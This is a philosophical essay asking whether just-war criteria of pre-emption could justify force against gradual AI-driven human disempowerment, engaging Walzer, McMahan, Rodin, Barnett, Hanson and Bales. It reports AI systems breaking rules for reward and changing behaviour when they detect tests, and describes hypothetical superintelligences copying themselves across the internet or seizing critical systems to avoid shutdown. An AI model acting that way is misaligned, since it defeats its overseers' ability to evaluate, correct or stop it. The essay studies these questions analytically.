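An AI system might itself intend harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it would not have to be conscious to do so, because developers train AI to pursue complex strategies whether or not it experiences anything. But they also argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do great harm without hostile intentions, such as by using up resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with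 someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

Walzer's condition of intent probably shouldn't require malice. If an engineer knows that there is a village in the valley and opens the sluices anyway, the villagers may surely use force to stop him, even if he doesn't hate them. But the condition does require someone who knows about the harm and decides to cause it. In unplanned displacement, thousands of people each contribute a little for ordinary reasons, and most of them don't believe that their actions will add up to displacement.

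The evidence about today's systems doesn't show an intent to displace anyone. Rendall and colleagues report that some systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, the score that developers use in training. That is worrying, but it is closer to cheating in an exam than to plotting against humanity. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This may be a good reason for caution, but Walzer wanted current and particular signs, and expecting future systems to seek power is more like Bacon's assumption that one's neighbours mean harm.

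Companies' intentions are easier to read, since they want to make money and say so. The most aggressive language about AI comes from the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at most mental work. If this language shows hostility to anyone, it is to China. A Chinese official might cite it as evidence of intent, but it isn't evidence that anyone meant to harm an American claims handler who has lost her job to software.

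### People who welcome replacement

Some people hold successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for worthy AI successors to replace humanity. Its best-known expression is a remark that Elon Musk attributes to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk told the jury that Page had predicted an AI utopia at a meeting in 2015 and, when Musk worried about the risks, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

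Musk was suing the company he had helped to found, so it suited him to say that he had founded it to protect people. But another account is consistent with his. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay about people in the AI industry who are untroubled that AI might push humanity aside. The essay recounts a conversation, described in the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. It calls such views niche in the AI world, though some influential people hold them.

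The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, has defended a version of the view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He argued that no single authority decides how the world should be run, so nobody can stop researchers from figuring out how intelligence works and then going beyond the human level. He also expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people should be proud of bringing this about, but he wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

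Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress, comes closer to announcing a programme. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early text from 2022, says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and recommends working directly on technologies that would move intelligence into non-biological forms.

Walzer would not consider most of this a threat, because under his rule about boasting, words alone are not enough. Sutton is mostly making a forecast, and predicting an outcome isn't the same as threatening to cause it. The accelerationists do have an aim, but they mainly propose leaving markets alone, because they think attempts at central control always fail. They would speed up displacement without steering it.

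Page is a harder case because Google builds some of the most advanced AI, so the words and the means to act on them are in the same place, as they were with Nasser. But Nasser announced his goal in public, with a blockade in force and an army on the border under his command. Page was talking at a private gathering more than ten years ago, and Google's engineers, managers and shareholders have reasons for building AI that don't depend on his opinions about cosmic evolution. An old remark is the kind of evidence that Vattel accepted and Walzer wanted to replace. Much stronger evidence would be a finding that Google had chosen a design because it removed human control, when a design that kept people in charge would have earned just as much.

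*Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives an example of a hidden aim becoming manifest. Scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to Earth, intercept its messages, and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens never meant to reveal this, but the messages make their intent plain and the fleet's course confirms it. Alexander thinks even Page would side with the humans here. He adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't want to replace us by force.

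An AI developer might intercept something similar in a system's records of its own planning. Ordinary testing is less reliable because the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, as Rendall and colleagues note. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of harmless aims, but it isn't evidence of a hidden plan either. If we treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, we could accuse any system or company.

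### Data centres and armies

Walzer requires enough preparation to make the hostile intent "a positive danger", so the preparation has to serve that intent. Companies are visibly building data centres on a huge scale, which makes preparation seem easier to establish than intent. But if nobody intends to displace people, the building isn't preparation in Walzer's sense, however fast the displacement happens.

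Mobilisation is good evidence of a hostile purpose because calling up reservists takes them away from their farms and offices, and a country gets little in return unless it fights or frightens someone. Walzer relied on this in his account of the 1967 crisis, where he judged that Nasser's military moves "served no other, more limited goal".

A data centre does serve other goals. An insurance company's claims system can run on the same chips as a program that designs weapons. Because data centres make money, companies would build much the same ones whether or not anyone wished to displace people, so the buildings are almost no evidence of such a wish. Rendall and colleagues face a similar problem with war between states. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity", although they think either might do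 so to prevent a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

The build-up could still be dangerous, because someone with a hostile plan could carry out most of the preparation in full view, at a profit, and look like everyone else. This is a weakness in Walzer's test. But if we relaxed the condition to cover that person, it would also cover everyone who had built a data centre for ordinary reasons.

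If we treat AI as a weapon, its build-up looks like an ordinary arms race, which Walzer does not count as a threat unless one side breaks an agreed limit. Few such limits exist for AI. The closest are assurances from several governments that AI will not make nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, and think automated launch might appeal to a weaker state that was falling further behind. Breaking such an assurance would alarm other states, but it would be poor evidence of a plan to displace people.

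Delegating decisions resembles mobilisation even less. A government that mobilises gains military force, whereas an official who hands decisions to a system he can't check loses some control. Delegation is also harder to undo. An army can go home in a few weeks, but a ministry that has dismissed its clerks can't quickly get their skills back. So delegation may well be more dangerous than mobilisation, even though it is weaker evidence of anyone's intentions.

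Some steps would count as preparation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It is hard to see why a system would do this except to stop people from switching it off. Similarly, a president who replaced the capital's police with machines that obeyed only him, when the human officers were cheaper and did the job well, would need to explain why. Evidence of directed displacement would have to resemble these cases, because a larger amount of ordinary automation would not be enough.

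### Why waiting is the easiest condition to meet

Delay is dangerous in slow displacement because people resist with the leverage they are losing. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and customers can boycott companies while they have money to spend elsewhere. Governments also rely on most people to obey the law and pay taxes without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of this leverage, and think it could leave people in a position "from which it is impossible to recover". Vattel had the same worry about rising neighbours, and asked whether it would be time to defend ourselves once we had lost the means.

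But Walzer's condition also covers "doing anything other than fighting", and the leverage that people risk losing by waiting is itself an alternative to violence. While workers can still strike and voters can still remove a government, they have better options than fighting. Once they have lost that power, violence would probably fail too, because the state would no longer need human soldiers. There might be a period in between when peaceful pressure no longer works but force still does. Anyone who says the time has come to fight would have to show that this period exists and that we are in it.

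They would also have to show that fighting would help, and it is hard to see how it would when nobody planned the displacement. If saboteurs destroy one company's data centre, its customers move to a competitor.

Someone who relies only on the danger of waiting is arguing for a preventive war. Walzer's *No Strikes*, a 2002 New Republic article against invading Iraq, gives this argument to an imaginary prime minister who wants "to attack now, while we still can" because a rival across the river is arming. The speech could be about AI with very few changes. Walzer replies that the danger in such cases is distant and speculative, while the harm done by the war is near, certain and usually terrible.

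Walzer did consider an exception, writing that modern weapons had perhaps narrowed the gap between pre-emption and prevention. His example was Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He described it as a matter of "now or never" because attacking later, with the reactor running, would have endangered civilians for miles around. This gives some support to the last-chance reading, on which defence is timely whenever waiting would remove the means of defence. But Walzer stressed that Iraq was formally at war with Israel and already visibly hostile, and he denied that the United States could use the same argument in 2002. So even in this exception, having a last chance to act was not enough to justify an attack unless there was already an enemy.

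Researchers who study AI and war also classify this reasoning as prevention. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to deny its advantages to their rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers thought such a state would "likely feel justified" in attacking, because the leading state's AI could look like an existential threat.

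The feeling is understandable, since the state might be in danger. But if danger alone were enough to justify striking first, either side could use that justification. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation where people fear that AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects people to try to shut it down. Both might have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

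### When a seizure comes last

When displacement ends in seizure, an enemy eventually appears. A general who sends automated units to surround the parliament meets all three of Walzer's conditions, because he has shown his intent and made his preparations, and any delay in responding would be disastrous. But a careful general would wait until nobody could stop him, so the conditions might be met only after defence had become impossible. Walzer's conditions were useful to Israel in 1967 because it could see the threat while its army was still intact.

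How serious this is depends on how long the last step takes. A human general would probably still need to win over some officers, move units and cut communications. This might take days, during which someone might reveal the plan. An AI system that already ran the army might need only minutes. Walzer's test assumes a period in which people know they are under threat and can still choose what to do, and in the worst case there would be no such period.

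We can count the earlier automation as preparation for the seizure only if it was part of a plan from the beginning and someone found this out in time. Otherwise the general did not prepare the seizure through automation, but is only taking advantage of what other people did for their own reasons.

The table gives a verdict for each condition on each path.

| Condition | Unplanned displacement | Directed displacement | Displacement ending in seizure |
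|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest intent to injure | No. Nobody aims at the overall result. | Only if someone uncovers the aim. Remarks in favour of AI successors are not enough. | Yes at the last step, and earlier only if someone exposes a plan. |
| Active preparation | No. The build-up has ordinary purposes and serves no hostile one. | Only where some step makes little sense without a hostile aim, such as a police force that obeys one man. | Yes, but perhaps only days or minutes before the end. |
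| Waiting, or anything short of fighting, greatly magnifies the risk | In part. People are losing leverage, but they can still use it peacefully, and force has no clear target. | In part at first. Yes if peaceful pressure has failed and force could still stop the agent. | Yes at the last step, when force may no longer work. |

### Vattel's criteria fit better

Walzer meant his conditions to replace Vattel's, but Vattel's fit displacement much more closely. A critic of the AI industry could easily find an example for each of Vattel's conditions: Page's remarks and the companies' past conduct for the record of ambition, the data centres for the gain in power, and lobbying against regulation for the refusal of guarantees about the future.

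*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses guarantees of this kind between states. It considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, even if it acquired AI that could easily overpower them. The paper presents this as one way to make preventive war less likely, and suggests that partial reassurance might be enough.

The United States can make such a promise because it has a government, but nobody can make one on behalf of the whole economy. A company that promised to keep people in charge of every decision might lose customers to rivals that hadn't. It might therefore refuse because it couldn't afford to agree, and we could infer little about its intentions from that. So even Vattel's criteria don't fit unplanned displacement perfectly. He thought power was a threat only when combined with a will to do harm, though he accepted a bad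 record and a refusal of guarantees in place of proof of that will.

Vattel's criteria fit slow displacement better, but they were a justification for preventive war, so a critic who relies on them is arguing for prevention, not pre-emption. The critic may be right about the companies' record and the growth of their power. But the objections to preventive war would still apply, including that it kills people who are not threatening anyone.

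### Political independence without an enemy

Walzer's own book contains a good reply to this. After discussing the 1967 war, he proposes a general rule that states may use force when failing to do so would "seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence". He adds that there are "threats with which no nation can be expected to live". A country whose elections no longer affect what its government does has surely lost its political independence, or most of it. If the loss is what matters, whether anyone intended it seems irrelevant.

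The wording of the formula doesn't support this. It allows force "in the face of threats of war", and Walzer compares the threatened state to a person hunted by an enemy who has announced that he means to kill or injure them. He presents the passage as part of an account of aggression, which requires an aggressor. But quoting Walzer isn't enough to answer the reply, because his formula could be too narrow.

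I think the stronger answer is that countries can lose their independence without anyone attacking them. Suppose most of a small country's young people emigrate to a richer neighbour, until too few are left to staff the government or the army. The country may then be unable to run its own affairs, but nobody would say this entitled it to bomb the neighbour for offering better wages. Its people don't have to accept the situation, and they might do a great deal to change it, but however serious the loss is, the neighbour hasn't attacked them.

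The formula does apply to directed displacement, provided someone can show who is directing it. A ruler who secretly worked to make his people helpless would be a determined enemy of the kind Walzer saw in Nasser. The formula might also apply between states, if one deliberately used its AI to make another defenceless.

Walzer's formula also concerns states. He argues that they are probably forced to fight sooner than a person in a settled society would be, because they have no police to call. People whom AI is displacing inside a working state do have police, courts and elections, so on this reasoning they should have to wait longer before fighting than Israel did. Displacement could eventually weaken those institutions so much that people are as unprotected as states are. They would then have a better claim to defend themselves, but they might be facing an automated army.

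## Whether a peaceful loss of power can be an attack

A country whose young people leave for a richer neighbour can lose its independence without anyone attacking it. Some writers on AI doubt that a peaceful loss of power to machines would even be a wrong. If they are right, looking for the moment of attack is pointless.

### Handing over power by law and trade

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has argued in several online exchanges that peaceful disempowerment would probably be good, or at worst neutral. He considers violent disempowerment, in which AI systems take power by force, bad. In the peaceful kind, people would hand over power through law and trade. AI systems would get legal rights and own property, and people would hire them to run more and more of society.

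Barnett thinks humanity will probably lose its power even if governments regulate AI strictly. He wants to speed up AI development anyway, because he expects it to lead to medical discoveries that would save billions of lives.

Barnett compares humanity's position to that of eighteenth-century aristocrats, who could have tried to stop the industrial revolution and might have kept their dominance for a few more decades. But they were individuals with different interests, and many profited from the new industries or became industrialists themselves. Their class lost relative power, but its members didn't necessarily live any worse, and most other people ended up better off. Barnett thinks people could lose power to AI in the same way. He adds that AI systems may have interests of their own that an impartial observer should count, and he compares this to letting children grow up and pursue their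 own goals.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The aristocracy's decline was good mainly because of what other people gained, and nobody now doubts that peasants and factory workers had interests. Whether AI systems have any is an open question. If they don't, the only gains to set against people's loss of power are the ones that people themselves receive. Aristocrats also lost privileges, such as a seat in parliament by right of birth, and mostly kept the rights that everyone else had. People displaced by AI could lose the ordinary citizen's share of influence, which isn't a privilege over anyone. (The comparison also suits Britain better than France, where the decline involved a guillotine.)

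A group can lose power against its will without being wronged. The dukes, for example, had no right to veto the railways. People who object to displacement therefore have to say what they are losing that is rightfully theirs.

One critic asked Barnett what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. He answered that people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retired people do. He said the law would protect them, just as it now protects each of us from the combined strength of everyone else. Another critic asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. This challenge seems fair because the people who enforce the law today mostly need its protection themselves. Barnett might reply that AI systems would also need property law to deal with one another. But they could have reliable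 laws among themselves that gave people no rights, just as human societies have often denied rights to outsiders.

### Descendants and invaders

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason for thinking there is no attack. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, he argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants", although people instinctively fear them as they would a hostile alien civilisation. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI human tendencies such as friendship, humour and respect for law, and Hanson expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they help to build.

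Hanson offers an analogy with settling space. He rejects the argument that nobody should ever leave Earth because space is much bigger and its people would eventually dominate us, or even kill us. In his view, it may make sense to take a side once there are two populations, but until then both groups are our possible descendants.

The analogy works for people who have not been born, since they are not yet on either side. But people now living on Earth have an interest in how the settlers will treat them. It would be reasonable to send a different group of settlers if there were good evidence that the first would come back armed. Descent does not rule out an attack either. A grown son who takes over his mother's house and leaves her without food has wronged her, and being her son hardly excuses him. Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which he says favours instincts to put our descendants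 first. That may be true, but people can disregard natural selection without doing anything wrong, as they do when they use contraception.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that fear of difference has a terrible history and that we should be wary of it. But he points out that some differences are worth fearing. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you may reasonably try to keep power away from him. Whether to fear AIs therefore depends on what they would be like, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson settles that question too quickly. An AI that developers have trained to fit into the human economy need not have anything like human values. Hanson also relies on legal and social pressure to restrain AIs, as it restrains people, but Carlsmith doubts that this would be enough if AIs had most of the hard power.

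Hanson also argues that our human descendants may end up with values as alien to us as any AI's, because human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and not mainly because people reasoned their way to better ones. Carlsmith finds this argument more interesting, but replies that if it is true, and we care about the future, we have a reason to exert more control over the future, not to stop worrying about AI. He admits that the thought of controlling later generations' values makes him uncomfortable.

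Hanson has conceded that displaced generations could hope to retire on their investments, but that this is far from assured. His argument works best as a warning against treating AIs as enemies before they have done anything, but it doesn't show that an AI could never attack us.

### Buying the farmland

A reader put a harder case to Barnett, in which AI systems break no law but, over months or years, leave large numbers of people unable to provide for themselves. For example, the systems might buy up farmland and use it for something else.

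Suppose AI-run companies want land for data centres and solar panels, and offer farmers twice what their fields would earn from wheat. Each farmer sells willingly and gets rich. As more fields go out of production, the price of bread rises. People with shares in the companies can still afford it, but people who have lost their jobs to AI can't, and many of them end up hungry even though every transaction was legal.

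Barnett answered that it would be bad if AIs' actions left a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, but just as bad if humans' actions did. He thought the more important question was whether this would happen, and he expected that it wouldn't. He argued that automation would create so much wealth that people could live on dividends, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives, or wages from the few jobs that customers prefer a human to do, such as childcare.

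This concedes that a transfer of power can be lawful and peaceful and still be terrible, so being lawful and peaceful isn't what makes it good. Barnett's verdict depends on a forecast of abundance, and on the abundance reaching people who own little. Most of the incomes he lists depend on someone else's generosity, on owning assets, or on a government that no longer needs its citizens' work. His forecast may be right, since a very rich economy could feed everyone for a tiny share of its output, but the critic only needs to show that it could fail.

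Barnett's concession doesn't make the purchases an attack. The reader suggested that they might be an indirect form of violence. That would be right if a buyer bought the fields to starve people, because he would in effect be laying siege to them, but a company that only wants a site for solar panels isn't doing this.

Even a peaceful sale of land is backed by some force. If hungry families start planting potatoes on the field, the owner will call the police, who will remove them. This is true of all owned land, so it can't be what turns a sale into an attack. But property rights have limits in an emergency. Grotius held that in extreme need the original common right to use things revives, so a starving person who takes food isn't stealing, though he should pay for it later if he can. On this view, an owner whose guards shot starving people would be attacking them. The farmland case could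 therefore include an attack with a definite date, but the attack would be the shooting, not the purchases that led to it. Long before then, a working government could restrict land sales or ration food.

### Who agreed?

Barnett's peaceful path is supposed to be voluntary, but people on it agree only to individual transactions, and nobody ever agrees that humanity should give up its power. The farmer agrees to sell a field, and an insurance company agrees to buy software. The claims handlers replaced by the software haven't agreed to anything, and neither have the people who pay more for bread.

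Barnett could say that ordinary economic life is like this. When a supermarket opens and the village grocer goes bankrupt, the grocer didn't consent, and he has no right to stop his customers from shopping elsewhere. This is correct, but the supermarket can ruin him without his consent and not wrong him only because he never had a right to his customers. If people do have a right to some say over how they are governed, it matters a great deal whether they agreed to give it up.

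Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which firms that keep people in charge lose business and countries that hold back fall behind. This pressure doesn't make each decision involuntary, or every price cut would be a form of coercion. But if no firm or country can refuse without being ruined, their choices are poor evidence that people wanted the result. A better test would be whether people had a real chance to refuse together, through elections or a treaty. Barnett objects to a violent takeover partly because it goes against the wishes of human society, so he should care whether people had that chance.

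Even a fair vote to transfer power permanently to AI would leave a minority who had voted no. A majority can normally bind a minority because the losers can try again at the next election. That justification fails if the decision makes later elections meaningless. The same problem arises for children and people not yet born. Every generation makes choices for the next, such as building cities or running up debts, and we don't usually consider that an attack on the young, who can normally change course when they grow up. A permanent transfer of power would take that chance away.

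Dissenters are also a problem for anyone who calls for force. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, McMahan considers the argument that the risks of a defensive war don't count against it if the citizens accept them. He replies that some citizens never do, and that children can't. The harm they would suffer has to count, although he would discount the total according to how much popular support the war has. A group that takes up arms against displacement likewise chooses for everyone who would rather put up with it than live through a war.

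### An invasion without bloodshed

The owner who uses force only against people who resist resembles the invading army in a case from the philosophy of war, the bloodless invasion. A foreign army crosses the border only to take over the government, and will kill only if the inhabitants fight back. McMahan calls such cases lesser aggression and illustrates them with John Steinbeck's novel *The Moon Is Down*, in which the colonel of an occupying army tells a mayor that the occupation is "more like a business venture". The colonel needs the town's coal and would prefer not to hurt anybody.

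In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, David Rodin argues that most people are wrong to believe that a country may fight such an invasion. He begins with the American firm Kraft's takeover of the chocolate company Cadbury in February 2010. Quakers had founded Cadbury in 1824, and it had built a model village for its workers. Within a day of the takeover, the chairman, the chief executive and the finance chief had left. Kraft then closed a historic factory it had said it would keep, and 400 people lost their jobs. A community with its own values and nearly two centuries of history had lost its independence, but nobody suggested defending it by force.

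Walzer bases a state's right to fight on the value of the common life that its people have built. Rodin asks why Cadbury's common life gave it no such right, even on a smaller scale. The legality of Kraft's takeover can't be the whole explanation, because killing a Kraft officer would have been wrong even if the takeover had been fraudulent and there had been no other way to stop it. If Kraft's agents had also attacked a security guard while breaking into an office to forge documents, people could have used force to save the guard's life, but the threat to Cadbury's independence would have added little or nothing to that permission.

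Barnett objects to takeovers that are unlawful or violent, and Rodin's variations show that unlawfulness and violence are separate questions. A fraudulent takeover is unlawful but doesn't justify killing, and a lawful purchase of farmland might leave people starving. Rodin judges whether lethal force is proportionate by what people stand to lose. He allows it only against threats to vital interests, such as life, bodily integrity, freedom from slavery, and not being driven permanently from one's home.

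The usual reply is that the invader does threaten lives, since he will kill anyone who resists. Rodin responds with a case in which an armed man moves into your house, eats your food and makes your family do the work, but will hurt no one unless you resist. You could defeat him, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin suspects that most people would think it wrong to fight, at least until the man was likely to kill someone whatever you did. A threat to kill people who resist is therefore often a reason not to resist.

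Seth Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, argues that the usual reply is circular. The defender justifies killing the invader now by the danger she will face later. But if the invader fights only in self-defence, she will face that danger only because she tried to kill him first, so it counts in her favour only if the killing was already justified. In Lazar's example, if you tried to kill a man for insulting you, he would try to kill you, but this doesn't make killing him a proportionate response to the insult.

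Rodin concludes that there is no right to fight a purely political invasion, though he thinks such an invasion a great evil and wants other ways to prevent it. Lazar is reluctant to give up that right, and takes the problem as evidence that war is not just individual self-defence on a larger scale. He suggests that war may protect collective goods, such as a political community's independence, whose value is more than the sum of what each citizen gets from them. He admits that nobody has yet worked this idea out properly, and that people have used such ideas to excuse some of history's worst atrocities.

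McMahan takes a position between the two, that war against lesser aggression is only sometimes permissible. Before the Falklands War of 1982, the islands had about 1,800 inhabitants, and Argentine rule would probably have changed their daily lives very little. About 650 Argentine combatants died in the war and 1,100 were wounded. McMahan thinks it is a serious question whether the war was proportionate, and asks what we would say if keeping the islands British had meant killing 10,000 or 100,000 people. Helen Frowe (2015), in *Can Reductive Individualists Allow Defence Against Political Aggression?*, also denies that individualists must give up national defence. She holds that the same rules govern killing in war and killing between individuals, and that these rules can still permit wars for political goods such as sovereignty.

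All of them are discussing an army. The reply that the invader will kill those who resist doesn't apply to slow displacement, because usually nobody threatens to kill anyone when, for example, a ministry hands its decisions to software.

Lazar also considers a different reply, which fits displacement much better. People who let a bloodless invasion succeed leave themselves exposed to worse treatment later. Displacement raises the same worry, since comfortable people who have lost their influence could one day lose their food as well. Lazar classes this argument as preventive, not pre-emptive, and thinks it weak. The later harm is speculative, and the further off it is, the harder it is to hold the people one would be killing now responsible for it.

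Another proposal is to add up everyone's smaller interests until the total is large enough to justify killing. Billions of people have some interest in keeping control, so the total would be huge. Lazar objects that on this reasoning India could justifiably kill more people than Pakistan in a dispute over the same land, because it has about six times as many citizens. A further difficulty is that the total might favour AI systems if they have interests, as Barnett suspects, and outnumber us.

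The appeal to collective goods carries over best, since a community can lose its independence with or without soldiers. It explains why displacement could be a grave loss even for people who stayed comfortable. But Cadbury's independence was also valuable, and nobody was permitted to shoot to protect it. Lazar gives a similar example, in which a driver innocently has an accident outside your house and blocks your way to the polling station. He thinks you may not harm her to clear the road, even if this happened at every election. Losing the vote for good is serious, but in his view it doesn't justify killing innocent people.

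Rodin's exception for vital interests may cover more cases. He counts an aggressive act that foreseeably leaves a population without a functioning state as an attack on their vital interests, even if the aggressor doesn't intend this, because people need such a state to be secure in almost any of their rights. If AI left people with no working government and no food, they would lose the kind of thing Rodin thinks people may defend by force. But he still requires an aggressive act, and a large number of ordinary purchases may not include one.

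### Economic pressure in the 1974 Definition of Aggression

Under international law, aggression requires armed force. The Definition of Aggression, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 14 December 1974, begins with "the use of armed force by a State", and its examples include invasion, bombardment and the blockade of ports. An invasion counts even if the soldiers never shoot, because they still cross the border.

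Economic pressure isn't on the list, although some governments had wanted to include it. In the early 1950s, Bolivia proposed covering measures that endangered another country's basic economy. Two days before approving the definition, the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another. But it kept economic coercion separate from aggression. Otherwise, a country facing sanctions or high tariffs could have claimed to be under attack. Under the definition, outbidding a country's people for grain isn't aggression, although starving one of its ports with a naval blockade is.

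The Security Council may decide that acts not on the list also amount to aggression, but the definition covers only what states do to one another. It would not cover a company that bought up farmland or an AI system acting for itself. People who call economic displacement an attack are therefore using the word in a sense that governments considered and left out. This doesn't settle the moral question, since the drafters weren't thinking about AI.

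### Which losses wrong people who are alive now

"Disempowerment" covers losses of very different seriousness. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three of them in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, and mostly leaves aside how bad each loss would be, but his terms are useful for slower changes too.

Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. The hungry people in the farmland case suffer this loss. It is the most serious of these losses for anyone alive now, and the only one that is certain to threaten what Rodin calls vital interests if it goes far enough. It can happen without hostility. Bales notes that many AI systems, each taking only a little, could together leave people without enough, as a plague of locusts can strip a region bare. Locusts can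 ruin a farmer without committing aggression against him.

Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over her players but doesn't dominate them, because they have agreed to it and she uses it to help them. Bales mentions two views about what makes the difference. On the first, power over people is domination unless whoever holds it uses it for their benefit. On the second, it isn't domination if they in fact benefit, even if that isn't the holder's aim. In a society where AI systems run everything and people live well as a side effect, people are dominated on the first view, which Bales prefers, but not on the second.

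If he is right, domination wrongs living people even when it does them no harm they would notice. It is a reason to protest, strike or vote against whoever set up the arrangement. It is much more doubtful that it could justify killing, because on Rodin's account the domination would have to come close to slavery.

Bales calls humanity disenfranchised if people no longer influence the overall course of civilisation. He imagines that people keep Earth and flourish there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and decide what happens in it. It is hard to see which living person this would wrong, since none of us had a claim to run the galaxy. A citizen whose vote no longer affects her government, by contrast, has lost a say she already had.

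In a footnote, Bales considers a society in which AI systems have moral status and greatly outnumber people. He suggests that once such a society existed, it might be fair for the AI systems to have most of the influence. But he denies that this makes the outcome desirable while people are still deciding whether to create such systems. People alive now can therefore refuse to create them without showing that anyone is attacking humanity. If they wait, and Bales's suggestion is right, their grandchildren might no longer have a right to take the power back.

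## Who could be answerable to defensive force

Even if displacement took something that people had a right to defend, they could not use force against the trend itself, only against particular people. Whoever uses force has to explain what those people did to lose their usual protection. McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* begins with an argument that seems to make this easier to explain than it was for Walzer, but ends by making it much harder.

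### Why an attack might matter only as evidence

Defence always concerns harm that has not happened yet. If a man has hit you twice, you can defend yourself only against a third blow. McMahan concludes that all defence is in a sense preventive, and asks why an attack must be under way or imminent before anyone may respond. An attack is very good evidence of more harm to come, which is the obvious reason for the requirement, but an attacker may be incompetent, repent or fall ill, and a distant attack is sometimes more certain than one in progress.

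McMahan's example is the Paralysis Case. In about a week, an illness will begin to paralyse you completely but temporarily. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining the plan to an accomplice, and you find a diary where he has worked it out in detail and written that the prospect of punishment won't stop him. You foolishly go to the police without the diary, and your enemy, a former psychiatrist, persuades them that your illness is giving you delusions. You can't hide, because only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy now if you have no other option.

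The law would not allow the victim to kill before an attack is imminent, partly because the police are supposed to make such killings unnecessary, and partly because waiting gives a potential attacker every chance to change his mind. But in this case the police have failed, and people can also change their minds during an attack. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, would drop the imminence requirement altogether. If force is the only way to stop an attack, a victim who has to wait until it is imminent may have no defence.

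This case is good support for the last-chance reading. People who fear displacement could say that they too are becoming paralysed and should act while they can still move. But the case also includes an enemy with a diary, and the illness isn't what makes the killing permissible.

### The boy with the dangerous genes

McMahan's Future Killer Case describes a danger without an enemy. Doctors discover a rare combination of genes that gives its carriers a more than 99% chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they get. They find it in a five-year-old boy who torments animals and collects their bones but has committed no crime.

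Many people would reluctantly agree to isolate him for life. McMahan points out that this would be a quarantine, not a punishment, and would wrong the boy, who has done nothing to lose his rights. The rest of us would owe him compensation, including a life as normal and happy as we could make it. Killing him would be wrong even if it were somewhat more reliable than isolating him.

The boy may be at least as dangerous as the enemy with the diary, so danger can't be what makes the enemy liable. Like the genetic test, a forecast of displacement could be very accurate without identifying anyone who has done anything to become liable. Governments may not need to find someone liable in order to regulate AI, just as health officials may quarantine people who caught a disease through no fault of their own. But killing people is much harder to justify when they aren't liable.

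### An offence, a plan or an intention

McMahan accepts three grounds on which someone who is not yet attacking can be liable.

An earlier offence is enough to make someone answerable to defensive force if the future attack would be part of the same threat. McMahan imagines a woman whose husband is holding her captive at home for two days, until he leaves for a year of military service overseas. He has a history of extreme violence in jealous rages, is constantly drunk, and is convinced that she will be unfaithful while he is away. He has threatened to beat her if she tries to leave, but has not yet attacked her. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him. McMahan thinks that the captivity and the danger to her life together justify it, so she may kill him in his sleep.

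The captivity counts because it makes it easier for the husband to kill her and is evidence that he might. If he were also cheating on his taxes, that wouldn't count, because tax fraud doesn't put her life at risk. McMahan suggests that Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran in 1967 can be understood the same way. It was arguably too small a wrong to justify a war on its own, but it was part of a larger threat.

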